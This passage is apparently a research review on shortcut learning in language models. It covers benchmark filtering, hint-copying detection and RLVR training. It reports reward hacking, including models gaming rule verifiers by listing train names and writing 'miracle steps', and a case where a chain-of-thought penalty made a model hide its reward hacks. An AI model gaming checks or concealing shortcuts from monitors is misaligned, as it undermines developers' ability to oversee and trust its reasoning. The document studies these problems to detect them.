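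In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger edited 600 examples this way. In one example, the hypothesis was that a little girl was riding her ox in a desert. They moved her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment. On the unedited SNLI test, a partial-input model had scored 70% and a full-input model 91%, so a large part of the full model's score could in principle have come from shortcuts. Yet the full model got between 75% and 90% of the edited examples right for seven of the eight kinds of label change, and 42% for the other, neutral to entailment.

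Writing such edits by hand is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* describes an automatic version, which replaces the premise with one from another example chosen at random. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. GPT-3 changed its answer less often when its prompt contained more worked examples, even though its ordinary accuracy went up. This test is easier to pass than the handmade one, because a model could answer "neutral" when the sentences have no words in common and still rely on the hypothesis alone when they are about the same thing.

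A model may also do worse on a changed question because the wording or format is unfamiliar. In *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?*, Mousavi, Cecchinato and colleagues (2025) measured how much such details matter by giving three tests of social reasoning to five models, from GPT-3 to o1. One of the tests, ToMi, asks where characters in a story believe an object is. About 30% of the answers marked wrong were correct but less specific, such as the room instead of the container. GPT-4 scored 70% on the original ToMi questions and 85% on a cleaned set. Another test asks four questions about each story. GPT-4 got all four right for 39% of the stories from a clinical source, and for 67% when it was given additional context.

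Mousavi and colleagues regard this sensitivity as a sign that models match surface cues instead of reasoning. That conclusion seems too harsh when the sensitivity is to added context, because people normally see a story's questions together and might also do worse without the earlier ones. But swings of 15 or 28 points are as large as many of the drops other papers attribute to shortcuts.

A control can separate the effect of new wording from the effect of losing the shortcut. Suppose a model scores 80% on the original questions, 74% on reworded questions where the shortcut still works, and 60% on similarly reworded questions where it fails. New wording explains about six points of the drop, leaving 14 for the shortcut. The 14-point estimate is reliable only if the last set isn't harder for some other reason. *Auditing Failure Attribution* uses a stricter method that moves one cue and changes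 nothing else, so any change in the answer must come from that cue.

### Asking for the answer early

A model that copies its answer from a hint has the answer before it writes any reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use this to detect copying. Their method, TRACE, works as follows:

1. Record the model's chain of thought.
2. Cut it off at several points and make the model answer immediately.
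3. At each point, estimate how often the answer would earn the reward.
4. Plot these rates against the share of the reasoning that the model kept, and measure the area under the curve.

For example, the reasoning might be cut at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that copies might be right 90% of the time at every cut, which gives an area of 0.9. A model that has to work out the answer might be right 0%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 90% of the time, which gives an area of about 0.31.

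To test the method, the researchers trained models on mathematics problems whose prompts contained the right answer disguised as a problem number. The models learned to copy this answer without saying so. In one solution, a model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 equals 48. The product is 96, but 48 was the right answer to the problem.

The researchers then replaced the right hint with a wrong one and counted an answer as copied if the model now failed. This also catches models that copied the hint but could have solved the problem without it, which a comparison with and without the hint would miss. TRACE's results therefore depend on labels from a test that changes the question. Unlike that test, TRACE can work when nobody knows where the hint is. When the researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and gave the groups to a language model, the model correctly identified the problem number as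 the hint.

One experiment compared TRACE with larger language models that read the chain of thought to look for signs of cheating. It scored each method by F1, which is high only if the method catches most of the copied answers and raises few false alarms. For a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while the larger model levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1. Real hints are likely to be less obvious than these planted ones, so both methods may do worse outside the experiment.

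An early answer may also mean that the question is easy. A model that knows the capital of France will give it correctly wherever its reasoning is cut off. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS could answer accurately from the start of their reasoning on MMLU, where most questions require recall, but needed more reasoning on harder science questions. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) found that models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened it by up to 55% and hardly affected performance. A model can also take the intended route without writing it down, as Gemini 3 Pro apparently did on many of Greenblatt's two-step questions.

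Some studies look for an early answer in the model's internal state instead of making it reply. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports finding no early answers this way in a 7-billion-parameter model on multiple-choice questions. Just before the model first mentioned an option it would not end up choosing, the researchers could identify that option from its internal state 79% of the time, but the final choice only 30%. A signal that looks like an early decision may therefore only reflect what the model is about to write. The paper doesn't treat its result as contradicting *Reasoning Theater*, which used larger models.

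To account for easy questions, TRACE flags only scores above the same model's average before training. This works badly if the model already copied hints before training, because the threshold is too high. Honest answers can also exceed the threshold if training makes the model write more than it needs to. Wang and colleagues suggest checking for this on questions known to contain no hints.

### What wording cues were worth in medical questions

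*MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited six sets of multiple-choice medical questions with images, 7,706 questions in total, by removing parts of the input and by editing single cues. Averaged over 13 configurations of open models, accuracy was 62.63% with the full input, 53.96% without the image, 43.84% without the question text and 29.71% with only the options. Random guessing would get about 22%.

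By the arithmetic above, the models got between 17% and 54% of the questions right both with and without the image. That range is too wide to show how often they needed the image.

Counting a question as solvable if the model answers it correctly from any partial input can also mislead, because each extra test gives the model another chance to guess right. On one set with five options per question, GPT-5.4-nano got 36.7% of the questions right in at least one of two partial-input tests, but only 26.7% with the full input. Two independent random guesses would include the right answer 36% of the time (1 − 0.8²).

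Editing the answer options gives better evidence. GPT-5.4 rewrote the options to remove one cue at a time, keeping the same correct answer. Seventeen model configurations then answered both versions 20 times each. The table shows the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Cue removed | Questions | Average change | Change for GPT-5.4 | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is the longest | 306 | −6.58 | −1.8 | −10.7 (Qwen3.5-2B) |
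| Wording about place, direction or similar details sets the correct option apart | 101 | −4.77 | −0.5 | −8.1 (Qwen3-VL-32B) |
| Wrong options stand out through words such as "always" or "only" | 101 | −3.50 | −1.4 | −7.1 (MedGemma-4B) |

GPT-5.4's drops are all small enough to be chance.

After the length edits, models chose the lengthened wrong options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions more confusing, models should have chosen the untouched wrong options more often too. But the longer options may have sounded more plausible, so length itself may not explain the whole effect.

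The correct option was the single longest in 21.6% of the questions. If the cue raised accuracy by 6.58 points across those questions, it added about 1.4 points to the overall score. That is small compared with the 53.96% that the models scored without images.

Mentioning a cue was a poor sign that a model depended on it. In another experiment, the researchers removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images. Two MedGemma configurations had appeared to use the marks in 41% of their explanations, but their average accuracy rose slightly without the marks.

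The researchers also assembled a set of 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts by filtering and repairing questions from three of the six sources. Accuracy on this set was 5.21% without the image and 12.33% with only the options. Both scores are well below chance, which was at least 20% in the source sets. A model with no useful clues should score at chance, so the 5.21% means that the text usually led the models to a wrong option, probably because the selection favoured difficult questions that seemed to need the image.

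With the full input, the models scored 26.59%, slightly less than the 28.47% they got without the question text. Medical reviewers examined 70 of the errors and attributed 29 mainly to problems with the question or its data. Selecting questions that models get wrong may therefore have also selected faulty ones.

### Whether filtering makes a test fairer

Filtering can replace one shortcut with its opposite. In the 100-question test from the beginning of this report, the matching name is right 90 times. If a developer drops every question that a name-matching program gets right, the matching name is wrong in all ten that remain, so a program that always picks the other name scores 100%.

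A filter that removes questions one model can answer from the options alone may miss questions that other models can answer that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from an official exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 38.3% correctly from the options alone. Ovcharov gave it each question's options in eight random orders and mostly kept questions it got right no more than four times, leaving 8,128. With only the options, Haiku scored 20.4% on these, but GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3%.

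Some apparent successes came from a preference for certain letters. If a model picks letter *j* with frequency *q*ⱼ and that letter is correct with frequency *g*ⱼ, the preference alone earns

*q*_A*g*_A + *q*_B*g*_B + *q*_C*g*_C + *q*_D*g*_D.

Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time. Its letter preference alone would score 28.7% on this set, and it scored 29.2%, so it got almost nothing from the content of the options. GPT-5.6's letter preference alone would score only 25.0%.

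The stronger models can probably recognise which option describes real law. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently, and the options include "perform minor everyday transactions" and "perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows the Ukrainian civil code can pick "minor" without seeing the question. This takes legal knowledge but not the ability to apply it to the question.

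Rewriting the wrong options did not make the set neutral either, as accuracy without the question fell to 16.8%. A different exam avoided the problem with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and mean nothing on their own.

Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* that filtering made tests harder for every model, but especially for the model used to filter them. Li (2026) explains in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* why a model can't gain from its own vote. Suppose four models vote and a question stays only if fewer than two of them solve it. A model's vote matters only when exactly one of the other three solves the question. In that case the question is removed if the model also solves it, so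 the model's vote can remove only questions it got right.

Filtering can also put models related to the voters at a disadvantage. On a programming test, Li found that when half the voters came from one model line, other models from that line were at a modest disadvantage. In MMLU-Pro, rankings changed mostly among descendants of Llama 2, whose line had half the votes, and among models scoring near chance. Li did not establish any reversal among the voting models and systems unrelated to them, so filtering doesn't make every ranking unreliable. Developers can check for this bias by reporting results before and after filtering, including for models that didn't vote.

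### Comparing the tests

The table also includes two methods from earlier sections: looking for the bridge entity inside a model, and having a judge read the model's written solution.

| Test | What a positive result shows | Main false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Remove part of the input | A shortcut may be available | Lucky guesses, or a model that uses the intended route when it sees everything |
| Change the question so that the routes disagree | The answer followed the shortcut, if the model gives the shortcut's answer | Unfamiliar wording or a faulty edit, if only accuracy falls |
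| Edit a single cue | The cue affected the answer | The edit also made a wrong option more plausible |
| Ask for the answer early | The model didn't need the rest of its written reasoning | An easy question |
| Look for the bridge entity inside the model | The expected intermediate step left no detectable trace | The method looked in the wrong place |
| Have a judge read the solution | The written solution skips an essential step | A valid but unusual method |

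## What training on final answers does when shortcuts exist

Many developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more likely. Unlike the models fine-tuned on FORT searches, a model in RLVR tries its own ways of reaching an answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so a right answer from a shortcut gets the same reward as one from careful reasoning.

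### Two routes to the same reward

Suppose a model has two ways to attempt a problem. It takes the intended route with probability *q*, and this route gives the right answer with probability *a*. Otherwise it takes the shortcut, which gives the right answer with probability *b*. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the expected reward is

*R* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*.

A neural network usually represents such a choice with a number called a logit, written *z* here, where *q* = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*). Raising *z* makes the intended route more likely. The derivative of *q* with respect to *z* is *q*(1 − *q*), so

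d*R*/d*z* = *q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*).

Suppose the model takes each route half the time, with *a* = 0.6 and *b* = 0.9. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.075. Training moves *z* in the direction that raises the reward, so here *z* falls and the model takes the shortcut more often. The formula doesn't depend on whether the reasoning is sound. A model that guesses an answer and only checks that it fits, as in solution hacking, gets the same reward as one that derives it.

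The factor *q*(1 − *q*) is largest when the model uses both routes equally often. If it takes the shortcut once in 1,000 attempts, the gradient is about −0.0003, which is 250 times smaller than when it uses the routes equally. A shortcut can therefore stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Once the model almost always takes the shortcut, it is also slow to return to the intended route, even if that route has become the better one. It also uses the intended route less often during training, so *a* has less chance to improve.

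Adding questions that defeat the shortcut can change the direction of training. If the shortcut fails on a share *m* of the questions, and the model can't distinguish those questions from the rest, its success rate falls to 0.9(1 − *m*). This is below 0.6 only when *m* is more than one third, so a few questions like the Goldberg one would not be enough in this example.

The example shows that a developer can reward only correct answers and still train a model to reason less. It is simplified, because real models don't make a single choice between two routes, and both success rates vary from question to question.

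### No signal when every answer is right

Shortcuts can also stop a model from learning anything from a question. A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the rewards. If answer *i* earns *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all eight are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the model. Implementations add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

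For the Hilton question, all eight attempts might give "Conrad Hilton", four because the model recalled who founded the company and four because the name matched. All eight get the same reward, so training does not favour the four that used the fact.

In the two-route example, the model is right 75% of the time at first. If the eight attempts at each question are independent, all eight are right for 0.75⁸ ≈ 10% of questions. Once the model always takes the shortcut, it is right 90% of the time, and all eight attempts are right for 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% of questions. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic checking, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that groups of attempts with identical rewards are common even when the checker makes no mistakes. Some methods discard these groups, but the model still misses what it could have learned from a harder version of the question.

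### Weak options in multiple-choice training

Multiple-choice questions with implausible wrong options can cause both problems. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, studied what they call spurious rewards, which a model earns by choosing the right option after flawed reasoning. They write the probability of a right choice after flawed reasoning as

(1 − *λ*)*s* + *λ*/*n*.

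Here *n* is the number of options, *λ* is the share of random guessing, and *s* is the probability that the model picks the right option when it isn't guessing at random. Implausible wrong options make *s* larger.

If *λ* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.6, the probability with four options is 0.3 + 0.125 = 42.5%. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers it only to 35%, because the extra options affect only the random guesses. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones plausible enough to lower *s* to 0.2 reduces it to 22.5%.

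Guo and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train two models on MMLU-Pro questions with only two options, one right and one wrong. They selected the wrong option based on how often the model had picked it in earlier mistakes. The table shows accuracy on questions with ten options.

| Wrong options in training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| The one the model picked least often | 49.4% | 39.9% |
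| One at random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| The one the model picked most often | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Nine | 58.6% | 50.1% |

Using the weakest wrong option lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with a random one, while using the strongest raised them by less than a point. In this experiment, avoiding weak options mattered more than finding the strongest one. Using nine wrong options worked better still, partly because the training questions then had the same format as the test. Guo and colleagues found that models did worse when the number of options differed between training and testing.

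With the weakest options, the share of questions that the model answered correctly in every attempt rose quickly, and its responses got shorter. This is expected from the GRPO formula, because the model soon ran out of questions it could learn from.

The researchers then developed a method that repeatedly replaces the weakest wrong option with a newly written one that the model picks more often. They trained models on medical questions and averaged accuracy over five medical tests. Training on the new options instead of the originals raised average accuracy from 40.9% to 42.6% for Qwen2 and from 49.5% to 51.9% for Llama. The paper's headline gains, just over three points, are larger because they are measured against models without this training.

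In a sample of 200 pairs of responses, harder options reduced the rate of spurious rewards from 26% to 11%. A language model first judged whether the reasoning was sound, and people checked its judgements. Harder options can also introduce errors. For 4.4% of 5,000 questions, the method at some point produced a "wrong" option that meant the same as the right one, such as "thiamine" for "vitamin B1", but a separate check caught these.

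### Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

The clearest evidence that rewards can cause shortcuts comes from the logic puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and states which trains go east. The model has to write a rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so a checker usually applies the model's rule to the given trains and compares the results with the correct directions.

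A model can pass this check without a rule by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on. Since the task asked for a rule, this is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, not a shortcut answer as defined here. But training depends only on the reward, so the two-route argument applies in the same way.

Helff and colleagues detect such lists with what they call isomorphic testing. They rename every train and car but keep the colours and other properties. A rule about red cars still works, but a list that mentions train 0 fails because no train has that name any more. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. The test also catches lists disguised as rules. GPT-5 once wrote one whose condition was that the train had one of several cars, each identified by name.

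The table shows the number of shortcuts among 250 puzzles at each level of difficulty. The last column shows how many of the hard puzzles the model solved with a genuine rule.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
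| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

Shortcuts were rare on puzzles that the models could solve. GPT-5 nano solved only 3% of the hard ones but listed the trains in another 74%, so a checker that only compared directions would have scored it at about 77%.

More reasoning effort led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 83 at high. But the share of hard puzzles it solved also rose, from 8% to 44%, so some of the extra effort went into finding rules.

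Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR, because models trained without it, such as GPT-4o, took none. This comparison is fairly weak, because they had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts. Two OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR took none, while OLMo 3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, took 13.

The training experiment is much stronger evidence. It compared two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, each trained for about 500 steps. The two runs differed only in the checker, which used the original names in one run and new names in the other. The maximum reward was 10.

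The model trained with the original names improved equally under both checkers until about step 250. After that, its score with the original names kept rising while its score with new names levelled off, and by step 500 the two were about 3.5 points apart. The model trained with new names never developed a noticeable gap. The weaker checker therefore caused the shortcut in this experiment. But the experiment used only one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model, so it can't show how common the effect is in mathematics or in larger models.

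### Correct answers that appear from nowhere

In mathematics, a model can also get a reward for a correct answer that its solution doesn't support. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with an outcome reward. They had people examine its correct answers to competition problems and sorted the faults into six kinds.

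| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored condition | Dividing by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out both sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checking *n* = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring the result true for every *n* | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writing the correct *x* = 1003 after working that doesn't lead to it | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
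| Harmless error | Finding *x* = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

Some of these faults are only gaps in rigour. A solution that fails to rule out *x* = 0 may still contain every step the problem was meant to test. Miracle steps are the most likely to be shortcuts, since the model skips the derivation and still reaches the right answer.

To see where those answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately and collected its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's solution had contained a miracle step, compared with 63% of those where the solution had other faults. This suggests the model often had some access to the answer before it reasoned.

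Having the answer somewhere in a list of 64 is much weaker than knowing it. For one problem whose answer is 540, the list also included 600, 768, 1200 and 900. But answers in AIME, one of the competitions, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some answers in pretraining, though they acknowledge their evidence is only a correlation. If they are right, many miracle steps are a form of contamination, but an outcome reward would still reinforce them.

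### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Mang and colleagues also tried a process reward, which depends on the quality of the written reasoning. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution must establish. They then trained another small model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against these rubrics, and used its score in place of the outcome reward.

Verified Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts has the right answer and reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro judges to be sound. On the 2024 AIME, the score was 26.7% after training with the outcome reward and 62.6% after training with the rubric reward.

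| At least one of 1,024 attempts has | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| The right answer and sound reasoning | 26.7% | 62.6% |

Of the 35.9-point gain, 26 points came from finding right answers to more problems, and the other 9.9 came from a smaller gap between right answers and sound solutions. In the solutions the researchers examined, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and ignored conditions from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, possibly because the model wrote longer solutions with more chances for error.

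The experiment doesn't show that the rubrics themselves caused the improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro is much stronger than the model being trained, and both the rubrics and the example scores passed on some of its knowledge. Because of the cost, Mang and colleagues did not test Gemini as a direct scorer without rubrics. Gemini also judged the final solutions, although a manual check found no sign that it favoured the rubric-trained model.

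Pass@1024 is also a generous measure. The test has only 30 problems, and with 1,024 attempts at each, a judge that occasionally errs has many chances to accept an unsound solution. The measure also shows what the model can sometimes do, while a user normally sees only one answer.

The rubric scorer also made mistakes. Of the solutions it gave full marks, 17.6% were unsound. A model can learn to write solutions that score higher without reasoning better. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of another process reward in which rephrasing the model's responses removed 43% of the gain in reward.

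### Why random errors do less harm

A checker can make many mistakes without leading training astray. Suppose it accepts a wrong answer with probability *f* and rejects a right one with probability *g*, independently each time. A right answer earns 1 − *g* on average and a wrong one earns *f*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *f* − *g*.

If *f* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.2, a right answer earns 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, so *J* = 0.7. In the two-route example, the gradient becomes

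*q*(1 − *q*)(*a* − *b*)*J*.

As long as *J* is positive, the errors slow learning but don't change its direction. If the shortcut succeeds more often, the model still moves towards it, but more slowly. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a fuller theory of the same effect, and its experiments on programming tasks reproduced the predicted boundary at *J* = 0.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on programming problems with randomly altered rewards. Its average score stayed within 1 point of the error-free run's at error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. They caution that the true losses could be larger. Other models can be much more sensitive to reward errors. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training Llama 3.1 8B failed completely with 30% of the rewards reversed, even though *J* was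 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning.

Random errors in the reward mostly cancel out because a wrong answer that is rewarded once will probably not be rewarded the next time. A persistent error rewards the same wrong answer every time, so a model can learn to produce it.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic, using checkers with built-in flaws. Gupta and Joshi report that when wrong answers could pass by including the word "python", the model's true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the flaw worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it and learned almost normally. The two-route formula suggests this happened because, once the model can solve more than half of the problems, a trick that succeeds 50% of the time earns less reward on average than solving them.

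### When persistent errors did not spread

Persistent reward errors don't always come to dominate training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested errors already present in MBPP, a set of simple programming problems with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass all three. An extended version adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with each set of tests, in five runs of 400 steps, and preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the plan before the data existed.

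The model trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 points more reward in training than the other model. On new problems, scored with the extra tests, it did only 0.20 points worse (90% interval from 0.74 points worse to 0.42 better). The share of its rewarded programs that failed the extra tests barely changed, from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. About half of the programs that failed were definitely wrong, and many of the others failed only because the extra tests were faulty.

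Zhang then trained two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. For one of them, a Llama model, the test would have missed a rise of about four percentage points 63% of the time.

GRPO explains only part of the result. When a group contains both a right program and a wrong one that passes, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the wrong one. But in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false positive, so all the positive advantage went to programs that failed the extra tests.

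The more important difference may be how widely a trick applies. A wrong program that passes three weak tests usually works on only one problem, so learning it earns no reward on others. Listing the trains works on every puzzle, and including "python" works on every arithmetic question. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes on the problems where such programs kept appearing, which suggests that the weak tests missed existing errors but did not cause new ones.

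This makes name matching and similar habits more worrying than the average flaw in a test suite, because one habit can be rewarded on many questions. Zhang's models were also much smaller than Helff and colleagues' model, and may have been less able to find a general trick. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce the error.

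### Whether outcome rewards favour sound reasoning anyway

Training that rewards only correct final answers can also improve the reasoning behind them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that this usually happens. It proposes a measure called CoT-Pass@K, in which a correct answer counts only if the chain of thought is also correct.

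In the two-route example, the argument holds whenever *a* is greater than *b*. This is plausible for many hard problems, because a model that reasons badly will usually get them wrong. When Arcuschin and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet retry Putnam problems, it was right far more often without an illogical step than with one, so rewarding only the final answer would favour sound reasoning there. The same reward would favour name matching on questions where that shortcut is right 90% of the time. The effect of an outcome reward therefore depends on the training questions and on how well the model can already reason.

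Mang and colleagues' main comparison is between two kinds of reward. It shows that rubrics led to more sound solutions than outcome rewards did, but their results don't establish whether outcome rewards made the model's reasoning worse than it was before training.

In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) looked for changes inside a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at 13 points during training on school arithmetic. The model's first-try accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They planted errors in its reasoning and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the model's internal state. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 points, so training had not given the model a clearer internal representation of these errors. The only substantial change they found was at the final answer.

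This is limited evidence against the idea that outcome rewards improve the reasoning itself. Accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, which leaves little improvement to explain. A model can also come to make fewer errors without changing how it represents planted errors.

Higher scores after training are not good evidence of whether a model has learned to reason better or to rely on shortcuts. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little from random rewards or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but memorisation is one possible explanation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could complete the text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

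### When a penalty hides the shortcut

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally penalised a model for writing openly that it was taking a shortcut. A penalty for taking shortcuts was affecting what the model wrote in its chain of thought. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

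Cheng (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The figures come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. The shortcuts were reward hacks, a broader category that can include exploiting a faulty checker. The 61% measures how often the model used words associated with reward hacks, not how many reward hacks it used. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.

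In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the chain of thought, the model mentioned reward hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the other run.

Rubric rewards carry a similar risk, because they also depend on what the model writes. A model that recalls an answer can earn a better score by adding a convincing derivation, whether or not it used that derivation to reach the answer. Mang and colleagues counted miracle steps by having a judge read the solutions, so part of the drop from 175 to 50 could be miracle steps that the model had learned to disguise. Tests that change the question or ask for the answer early would be harder to game, since they don't rely on the model's account of its reasoning.
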